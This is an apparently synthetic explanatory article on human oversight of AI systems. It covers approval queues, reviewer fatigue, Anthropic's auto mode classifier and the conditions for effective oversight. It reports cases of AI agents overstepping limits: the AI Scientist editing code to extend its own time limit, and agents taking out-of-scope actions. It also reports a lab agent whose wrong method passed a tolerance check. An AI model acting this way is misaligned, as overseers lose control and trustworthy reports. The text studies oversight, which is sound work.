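# Human oversight of AI systems: approval queues, joint work, and how to specify and test oversight

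## What human oversight means: four competing accounts

Human oversight of AI is work that an organisation assigns to people to reduce the harm from using an AI system. These people, called overseers, monitor the system and intervene when it goes wrong. Engineers and psychologists have studied similar work for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Lawmakers addressed it more recently, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

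People use "human oversight" to describe quite different arrangements. Some mean consent, where no output or action takes effect until a person accepts it. Others mean a kind of risk control, which succeeds if it reduces harm, regardless of who approves what. A third account treats the person and the AI as sharing a task, with the person setting the goal and shaping the plan. Finally, some critics doubt that anyone can oversee certain systems, and think that requiring oversight of them gives false assurance.

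### A hospital that reads head scans with AI

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) work through a radiology case in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by twenty researchers from several disciplines. A patient who may have bleeding inside the skull has a CT scan of the head. An AI tool highlights suspect regions, gives a score for the probability of bleeding and can move suspect scans up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist reads the scan alongside the patient's history and earlier images, corrects the draft report where necessary and signs it.

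Two other people monitor this work. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer tracks the tool's performance over weeks and months, because its accuracy can drift when the scanners or the patients change. The radiologist can override the tool by rejecting, changing or reversing its output. A governance committee can go further and limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it.

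The tool can wrongly flag calcified tissue, and it can miss a bleed if the patient moved during the scan. The absence of a flag is reassuring, so a tired radiologist may spend less time on an unflagged scan than they would have if the hospital had no AI tool. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes two common terms. She uses "human in the loop" for human approval of an AI output and "human on the loop" for monitoring with the possibility of intervening. The hospital has both. A report takes effect only when a radiologist signs it, so the radiologist is in the loop. The order of the waiting list changes without anyone's decision, but radiologists can open a scan out of turn, so they are on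 the loop for that function. A scan showing a bleed that the tool missed can therefore wait behind the flagged scans before anybody has had a chance to disagree.

The company that builds and supplies the tool is its provider, and the hospital that uses it is its deployer. The provider decides what the screen shows and which controls exist, while the hospital decides who oversees the tool and how much time they get. One person can also hold two roles. The radiologist oversees the tool while using it to make a diagnosis.

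The tool described so far is a decision aid, which gives its output to a person who decides. An AI agent turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with tools such as files, browsers and code. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a language model that interprets the user's goal and breaks it into steps, and an action layer that executes those steps through connected software. The user delegates both deciding how to do the task and doing it. An agent in the same hospital might be told to clear the night's backlog of head scans. It would have to work out which scans to fetch, which reports to draft and which doctors to page, and it might revise that plan along the way.

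Someone overseeing an agent has to judge its method as well as its result. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, agents had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. One agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance. The researchers found the error only because they reviewed the agent's steps.

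### Approval: nothing happens without a person's consent

In the most familiar account of oversight, a person approves or rejects what an AI system produces or proposes to do. Xie and Cullen (2025) observe in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that practical readings of AI guidelines tend to fall back on examples like a clinician approving an algorithm's diagnosis or an analyst authorising an automated transaction. An approval queue is an arrangement in which outputs or actions wait for a person to accept or reject them one at a time.

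Companies and governments both hold this account. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it told users that the system asks permission before "actions of consequence" (quoted in Passi and Singh). *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds that the same idea is becoming the default safeguard in American public policy, from a White House policy framework to state rules on government use of AI. Spatola criticizes the idea but fairly describes its logic, which is that the system assists, a person reviews the output, and accountability stays where it was.

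Approval has two advantages. It identifies who made the decision, so a patient or a citizen has a person to hold to account. It also comes before the harm, which matters a great deal when nobody can undo the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of agents, treats a request that arrives after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

The same survey points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the low-level steps, so consent to the plan is not informed consent to everything done under it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot instead approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It requires approval only at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and would let organisations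 relax the requirement as an agent proves reliable. This is still an approval account, but it falls well short of the promise that the user is always in control.

### Risk control: assigned work that has to reduce harm

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, partly to agree on what oversight is. The framework by Gaube and colleagues grew out of that meeting. Its working definition of human oversight is, roughly, deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The risk may come from the system's processes, its outputs or the setting in which it is used. Technology may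 support the people overseeing the system, and the work is often spread across an organisation with regulations and budgets to respect. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

This definition requires oversight to be deliberate. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong flag has helped the patient but has not overseen the tool, because nobody gave the nurse that task, the training for it or a position in the organisation from which to do it. The definition does not mention signatures. Approving each output is one of several ways to intervene, and it is justified only if it reduces harm.

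Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the images never reach the tool's server, the radiologists read the scans without it. They need to know enough about the situation to take over safely.
- Error detection is harder, because the tool still gives an answer. The overseer has to notice that the answer is inadequate and decide whether to override it.
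- Synergy requires the overseer to override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, up to the point where person and AI together do better than either would alone. Researchers also call that result complementarity. A radiologist who rejects a correct flag has added an error that the tool did not make, so at this level oversight must also control the risks that overseers bring with them.

The strongest argument for thinking in terms of risk is that some harms cannot be seen in any single case. Gaube and colleagues describe a system that uses recorded interviews to score how well applicants fit a job. Poor audio makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager who reviews one applicant at a time may find each score plausible, but a technician who compares scores across groups can see the pattern.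 The framework therefore adds two slower kinds of oversight to the real-time kind: systemic oversight, which looks for faults across many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

The weakness of this definition is the word "sufficient". According to Langer and colleagues, a working group of lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight needs a normative judgement that legal criteria alone cannot supply. Somebody has to decide how many missed bleeds are too many. The definition identifies the quantity to be judged, which approval does not, but it leaves the threshold open.

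### Joint work: people and AI share the task

An approver first sees the AI's work when it is finished or nearly finished. People who think of oversight as joint work want the person involved earlier and doing more than accepting or refusing the result.

In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) distinguish tools that replace a person's expertise, such as an automatic gearbox, from tools that are useless without it, such as a stethoscope. They argue that a tool that tries to automate a task and falls short also makes a poor partner, and they give an example from radiology. In an experiment by researchers at MIT, a diagnostic tool called CheXpert performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design. It could not take in the medical histories and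 conversations that radiologists rely on, and when it disagreed with a doctor, she could only choose between its estimate and her own. Two clinicians who disagreed would have talked, and might have reached a third diagnosis. This is Autor and Manyika's interpretation, since the experiment they cite did not compare CheXpert with a tool built for that sort of exchange.

With agents, joint work largely means steering, that is, setting the agent's goals, limits, permissions and plan before it acts. There is some evidence that skilled users already work this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents and found four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. The first two happen before there is anything to approve.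 Twelve of the 17 worked for the researchers' own employer and nearly all used agents several times a week, so the interviews show that some developers oversee agents in these ways but can't show how common this is.

The case for joint work rests on knowledge that the AI lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) argues that oversight brings in the user's context, preferences and expertise as well as fixing errors. An instruction to clear the backlog does not settle whether a frail patient with an unclear scan should go ahead of a stable one with a clear bleed. A radiologist's views on that are most useful before the agent has acted on a different assumption.

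Some AI developers apply the idea to oversight itself, with people and AI sharing the task of checking. *RAI UK in conversation with Google DeepMind*, a talk announcement from King's College London, describes research that would combine people and AI to judge other AI systems. The aim is to judge them better than human or AI raters could alone.

Serious advocates of joint work want it only for some tasks. Autor and Manyika call it ridiculous to collaborate with a car's transmission, and they limit their case to tasks where full automation isn't feasible or where human expertise is needed as a fail-safe. They expect that boundary to keep moving as AI improves, so an arrangement that makes sense for one version of a tool may need a new justification for the next.

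### Doubt: a rule that nobody can follow

The critics focus on what overseers can do in practice. Spatola warns that policymakers may mistake human presence for human judgement. Passi and Singh make the same complaint about agents, calling oversight nominal when a user has a pause button but cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. *Human oversight of AI*, a review for general readers in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that people have trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems improve, and that overseers sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair.

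The doubters think weak oversight does damage as well as wasting effort. Because a radiologist signs the reports, a hospital may buy a tool it would otherwise have refused, and when a bleed goes unnoticed, the radiologist is blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb responsibility for failures that others shaped. Gaube and colleagues, who are building a framework for oversight, concede that oversight can create an illusion of control, citing Ben Green's 2022 critique of government oversight policies.

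*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises a more structural version of the doubt, about agents. If people keep intervening in single actions, the agent loses the autonomy that was the reason for deploying it, but if they intervene only on patterns across many actions, they are too late for harms whose pattern shows up only afterwards. More training or a better screen would not remove this problem, because the overseer's shortcomings don't cause it. It is less of a problem for the head-scan tool, which produces one output per patient and then waits.

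These writers agree that naming an overseer does not prove that oversight takes place, but few of them want to abolish oversight. Passi and Singh expect that agents will always need it, because failure is an ordinary part of how agents work, and want providers and deployers to carry more of the burden. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm, but looks for the remedy in relationships among the people around a system as well as in the match between one person and one machine.

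### The same hospital, judged four ways

Suppose that over one month at the hospital, radiologists signed every report, the senior radiologist audited a sample, and the safety officer saw no change in how often the tool raised a flag.

Someone who equates oversight with approval would accept the reports but object to the waiting list, because no one approved its order and a delay can itself harm a patient with bleeding in the head. The remedy might be a rule that a person confirms the order at set times.

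A risk controller would give the signatures little weight. They would look first at what share of the tool's errors the radiologists caught (the detection rate) and what share of its correct outputs the radiologists wrongly rejected (the false alarm rate), and then at whether patients came to less harm than they would have without this oversight. The steady rate of flags is weak evidence, since a tool can raise as many flags as before and miss different patients.

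An advocate of joint work is interested in what a radiologist can do besides accept or reject the tool's output. Recent surgery is one of the conditions that make this kind of tool less reliable. If the radiologist knows about an operation but can't use that knowledge until the tool has ranked the scan, the arrangement wastes it. A hospital also wastes radiologists' knowledge if it chooses the tool's settings without asking the people who read scans.

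The doubter would ask to see the rota, to check whether radiologists have enough time to oversee the tool. Gaube and colleagues list time pressure, interruptions and high workload among the constraints on radiologists who do this work. If a radiologist on the night shift cannot look at each scan long enough to find what the tool missed, the hospital has a record of oversight but very little actual oversight.

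### Where the accounts fit together and where they clash

An organisation can draw on several accounts at once. The Singapore Consensus combines approval at checkpoints with on-the-loop monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. Passi and Singh treat required approval before consequential actions as one of the settings a user can choose when steering an agent. The synergy that Gaube and colleagues rank highest among their three aims is close to what advocates of joint work want.

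The most practical conflict between approval and risk control is over attention. A senior radiologist can't countersign reports and conduct an audit in the same hour, so the hospital has to choose which does more for patients. Their defenders can also disagree about how to act on evidence. Suppose that for some class of scans, the tool made fewer errors alone than with a radiologist who could override it. A risk controller would then have a reason to drop the signature for those scans, but a defender of approval could accept the figures and still refuse, on the grounds that a patient is owed a person who is accountable for the diagnosis.

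Joint work can make the overseer less independent. A radiologist who helped choose the tool's settings understands it better than an outsider would, but she is also partly checking her own decisions. Researchers also disagree about whether such planning is oversight. The Dagstuhl working group on definitions limited the word to monitoring and intervening, and treated training, design and organisational conditions as things that make oversight possible. Dhanorkar and colleagues studied developers who set limits and revised plans before the agent ran, and counted that work fully as oversight.

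Doubters disagree with the other accounts about what to do when oversight turns out to be weak. The usual response is to improve it with more time, better tools or a different division of labour. Doubters want the hospital to also consider, from the start, not using the system for that task. Gaube and colleagues list how to respond when oversight cannot be achieved as a question their framework leaves open.

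## How approval queues work and why reviewers miss errors

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes approval as the most common safeguard on AI agents that act for a user. Software holds an output or an action until a person accepts or rejects it. How many errors that person catches depends on what triggers a review, what appears on the screen and how many other requests are waiting.

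### One request, from trigger to record

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, most steps that only read information go ahead without approval, while a command that could change something brings up a prompt. Anthropic's documentation shows an example prompt for running a project's tests. It contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a line stating that the command requires approval.

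The developer can approve the action, reject it, approve it and not be asked again about commands that begin the same way, or approve it and switch to "auto mode". In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) reviews actions instead of the developer. A rejection normally stops the agent unless the developer adds a comment, in which case the agent continues with the comment as guidance.

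When a developer chooses "Don't ask again" for a command, the software saves a rule that also covers later sessions in the same project, so a decision about one test run also applies to later ones. The rule records what the developer allowed, but not what they looked at or why they agreed. Few developers keep a fuller record. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, of whom only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

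In finance departments, employees commonly review the transactions for which an AI system's confidence falls below a set threshold. Cyprus Mail reported in December 2026 on a survey by the market intelligence firm IDC, in which 70 to 74% of finance and accounting respondents either reviewed only exceptions or kept people involved in most decisions, depending on the task. A confidence threshold saves reviewers a lot of work, but they never see the errors that the system makes confidently. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a different kind of queue, built by engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. A small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack.

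Approval prompts often give reviewers little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent permission systems, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A short command can start a long script, and the prompt does not show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and identified uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of them.

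Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display affects reviewers' decisions. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks normal because the recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the bad requests and took a median of 16 seconds. A second group, who also saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds. When the same facts were assembled into one statement of what the action would do, reviewers approved 24% and took 33 seconds. The difference between the log and the statement could be chance, but the statement was a large improvement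 over the conventional prompt. Reviewers took longer with it, however, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86%, down from 92%).

### What the clock allows

A reviewer who spends six working hours only on reviewing has an average of 7.2 minutes per case for 50 cases, or 43 seconds per case for 500. If opening the original document takes 30 seconds, the reviewer has nearly seven minutes left to think about each case when there are 50, but only 13 seconds when there are 500.

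The same calculation can start from the time a proper check takes. If each check takes three minutes, one reviewer can do 120 cases in a day, and 500 cases take 25 hours, which is slightly more than four reviewers can do in a day. An organisation with one reviewer must hire more, send fewer cases to review, let the backlog grow or accept shorter checks. Checks can become shorter without anyone authorising it, when a conscientious reviewer tries to clear the list before going home.

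Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues let through nearly a quarter of the bad requests, even though they judged only 12 requests in a session of about 20 minutes. At their pace of 33 seconds per review, 500 reviews would take about 4.6 hours and fit in a workday, but a reviewer on their four-hundredth case shouldn't be expected to perform as well as these volunteers did.

Developers who use agents face time pressure even without a supervisor's quota, because they turned to the agent to save time and each approval prompt uses up some of that time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

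### What Anthropic found when it tested its own prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its paid individual and team plans. In October, it said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), contains the largest published comparison of people and a classifier as reviewers of an agent's actions. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and it ran or commissioned the research.

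Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to the announcement. They rejected 39% of plans, which are outlines of the work that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex, though it concedes that most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. The plan figure shows that users are willing to say no, but not that they were catching errors, because someone can reject a safe plan just to have the work done another way.

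To get better evidence, Anthropic ran an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

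The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. These counts imply that both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the classifier blocked alone.

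People also did worse as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers had little at stake, since the code was not theirs and they could not lose any work through a mistake. Developers guarding their own files might do better. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which may have improved the testers' performance. The announcement calls them "professional testers", while its chart, as reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, labels them paid developers, so it isn't clear how much they resembled the product's users.

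A larger gap is the lack of a false alarm rate for this test. Every prompt that counted was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), offers some reassurance, because the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. However, it also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, on deliberately ambiguous tasks, the system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, or 70.3% counting only those that its classifier examined. Those tasks were designed to be harder than ordinary work and the classifier has changed since, but the 89% result clearly depends on the kind of danger in the test.

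Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison wasn't randomised, since users had chosen their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that people miss dangerous commands.

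### Why an approval rate proves nothing

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the share they rejected had fallen by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or newer users may have given it easier work. The approval rates are not enough to tell which of these happened, and the two posts do not describe how Anthropic drew either sample.

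Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 30. Another reviewer reads nothing and rejects 30 requests at random. Since 3% of all requests are bad, this reviewer catches about one bad request on average and rejects about 29 good ones. Both reviewers approve 97% of requests, but their detection rates are 100% and 3%.

A high approval rate can even be a sign of too much caution. If only one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, and a reviewer who approves 97% wrongly rejects at least 29 good requests in every 1,000. To interpret an approval rate, an organisation needs to know which requests were bad, and it can't learn that from the approvals alone. The experiment is much more informative than the usage figures because Anthropic knew the right answer to one prompt in every session.

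### Rare errors, long watches and habit

In its March post, Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The term groups together several causes that psychologists have studied separately.

One cause is that errors are rare, and people tend to miss a larger share of the things they seldom find. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a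 hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancers were common. The specialists doing the routine screening had missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers than the six radiologists did in that session.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for this low-prevalence effect. One is that people who almost never find a target may start to demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of such judgements, separates this demand for evidence from the ability to tell two things apart. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier studies of this shift. Another explanation is that people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they sometimes give that answer before they can stop themselves. *Reducing the low-prevalence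 effect with probe trials* reports that earlier attempts found the effect hard to remove.

Most of this research is about searching images rather than reading text such as a permission prompt, but the approval studies show a similar pattern. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were bad, and people with the conventional prompt stopped 45% of the bad ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants who approved each action one at a time stopped about 60% of those seven. Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to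 rarity alone, but they suggest that experiments with many bad requests overstate how well reviewers perform when bad requests are rare.

The effect also means that reviewers contribute less as an AI system improves. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, with the laboratory figures as a rough guide. If 100 are wrong, a reviewer who misses 16% catches 84 and lets 16 through. If the system improves until only 10 are wrong, a reviewer who misses 30% catches 7 and lets 3 through. Fewer errors get through overall, but the organisation now pays for 1,000 reviews to catch seven errors, and it would be wrong to assume that the reviewer still catches 84% of errors.

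Time spent watching is a separate cause of missed errors. People detect a rare signal less often the longer they watch for it, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) treats it as well documented. In the classic experiments, the signal appears briefly and then disappears, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so a tired reviewer can look again. Watching a running agent's log scroll past is closer to the classic experiments.

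Habit can persist even when a reviewer is well rested. A person who has answered yes to hundreds of similar prompts may come to treat the prompt as an obstacle. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. People may not notice or admit their own carelessness, so the true figures could be worse.

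Habitual approval seems to depend more on the prompt than on the person. Wu and colleagues asked developers how carefully they reviewed the code that an agent wrote, and how often they approved its actions without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who reported knowing of none (43%), so ignorance of the risks does not explain the habit. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. These are survey answers from volunteers, so they show an association but not its cause.

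When prompts become irritating enough, people remove them. According to Anthropic's August announcement, by June 2026 nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The "don't ask again" option treats repeated approvals as a stable preference. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against this, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

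Any of these causes could explain why Anthropic's testers got worse after 50 prompts, because by then they had been working longer, had practised saying yes, and had seen one safe command after another. Experiments could separate the causes. A break should restore vigilance but leave a habit largely intact, while a prompt with an unfamiliar layout might interrupt the habit. A larger share of bad requests should reduce the effect of rarity.

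Some errors get past people who are fresh and trying hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence they had in front of them. A shorter queue would not solve these problems of knowledge or information.

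### What queues are good for

The objections to approval queues apply mostly to long queues of similar, poorly explained and usually harmless requests. A bank that asks a director to confirm two unusually large transfers a week also uses an approval queue. The director has time to investigate each transfer, a page of explanation takes little work to prepare, and the money would be hard to recall once sent.

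Even the critics support this kind of approval for some decisions. Anthropic's August announcement still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes the consultant Dan Leiva, who compares much human approval to signing a form that no one reads. He still wants a person to make the final decision when it raises regulatory, ethical or legal questions. That person needs to be identified by name, have the authority to stop the process and be protected from punishment for using it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers also wanted their agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

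A short queue gives the reviewer more time for each request, but if nearly every request is fine, the reviewer still faces the low-prevalence effect. A good filter can both shorten the queue and raise the share of bad requests in it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, and a filter sends 50 requests to a person, including 9 of the bad ones. The person now sees one bad request in every five or six instead of one in a hundred, and has 20 times as long for each request. However, no one will review the tenth bad request. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm that request could do and how many of the 10 a tired reviewer would have found in the full queue.

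Queues also leave a record of who approved each request and when, which the organisation can check if a payment turns out to be fraudulent. But a name and a time show only that someone clicked "approve". Investigators learn far more if the organisation also keeps what the reviewer saw, how long the request was open and what reason they gave. Without those details, investigators may blame a reviewer who had only 43 seconds and a one-line description to judge the request.

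### If a classifier does the reviewing, is it still human oversight?

Auto mode, described in the March post, keeps the queue but takes the person out of most of it. Routine steps, such as reading files and editing them inside the project, skip the classifier. For most other actions, a fast first check decides whether to let the action through and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower check reasons about the case and makes the final decision. When blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands approval back to a person.

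One answer is that this is no longer human oversight. Oversight here means work assigned to people, and nobody does that work when a classifier passes a command that no person will see. Anthropic describes the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". It may be a better safeguard than the person it replaces, just as a circuit breaker is better than an employee who watches the wiring, but that does not make it human oversight. On this view, calling it human oversight would claim a human judgement that nobody made, which is the mistake critics find in rubber-stamping.

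The other answer is that people still oversee the agent, using the classifier as a tool. They decide which services to treat as trusted and what the classifier must always block, receive the cases it cannot settle, and can switch it off. IDC expects finance departments to move the same way, with employees designing, monitoring and improving automated processes instead of checking individual transactions. According to usage records that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced users of Claude Code allow automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, so fewer approvals need not mean less attention.

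Yan's experiment shows that writing rules in advance does not guarantee firmer control, and that a person can undo much of what a filter achieves. One group of participants wrote rules for actions such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions to the moment of action, and they then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Overall they stopped about 40% of out-of-scope actions, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed every action individually. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and correctly passed all seven out-of-scope ones to a person, but people approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals were reasonable. For example, most participants were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight, although nobody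 had asked it to.

Both answers can be right, depending on who has the job of checking the classifier. If a named person regularly examines samples of what it blocked and what it let through, has the time and authority to change its rules, and can suspend it, the organisation has human oversight of an automated control, and people are on the loop. If each developer accepts the default setting and never looks at it again, the organisation has an automated control and no human oversight of those actions. It may still be safer than it was when its developers clicked "yes" 97% of the time. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands in Anthropic's test, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Someone has to be responsible for finding those misses, because developers no longer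 see every prompt.

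## What an overseer must know, see and be able to do

Making someone responsible for the errors that a classifier misses does not mean that they can find them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to define what else an overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask when a person can reliably do that. Their answer has four conditions:

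- Causal power: the overseer can change the system, its outputs or their effects enough to matter.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce risks, while giving proper weight to the interests of users and other people affected.

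### One condition missing at a time

Suppose a factory worker sees that a robot is about to hit a colleague and presses the stop button, but the button is broken. The worker is alert, knows what to do and wants to help, and lacks only the causal power to stop the robot. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this button a pseudo-option. An organisation can also create one when its equipment works, by routinely ignoring what its overseers report. An unattractive option is still a real one. For example, a worker with a working button can stop a production line for no reason, even though doing so would be expensive and foolish.

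The power an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report faults to the provider. An agent may be able to change the controls, which would leave the user with much less power than the controls appear to give. Passi and Singh describe tests of the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

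An overseer can lose self-control even when the equipment works perfectly. Suppose an employee supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles with good displays, working controls and a sincere wish to prevent accidents. After hours in which nothing happens, the employee's mind wanders and they don't notice a vehicle getting into trouble. Sterz and colleagues count this as a loss of self-control if the job is so dull that a normal person could not stay attentive. The fault is then in the job, and reprimanding the employee would not fix it. Severe lack of sleep can also cause a loss of self-control. In their view, acting on reflex does not, so someone who slams a stop button within milliseconds is still in control of what they do.

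Their example of an overseer without the right intentions is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. This overseer has power, information and self-control, and uses them to do harm. Conflicting duties can also distort an honest person's intentions. A human resources manager may have to prevent unfair rejections and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite more people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it. Accountability can also discourage corrections, since overseers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could justify rejecting it.

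### A right answer by the wrong method

An overseer can lack epistemic access without realising it. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where a team writes repeatable tasks to test whether agents can do ordinary laboratory work in a way that scientists would accept. The team runs the agents under set conditions and examines the results and records afterwards. When an agent used one fruit fly to represent a whole group, the team did not notice for a time.

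The agent should have averaged each fly's speed with a light on and with it off, then averaged across the flies. It produced a tidy file with values within tolerance, and the team at first believed it had succeeded.

When the researchers reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had chosen a fly that had a lot of labelled data and happened to move at close to the average speed. It had then, in effect, copied that fly's data to represent all the others. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

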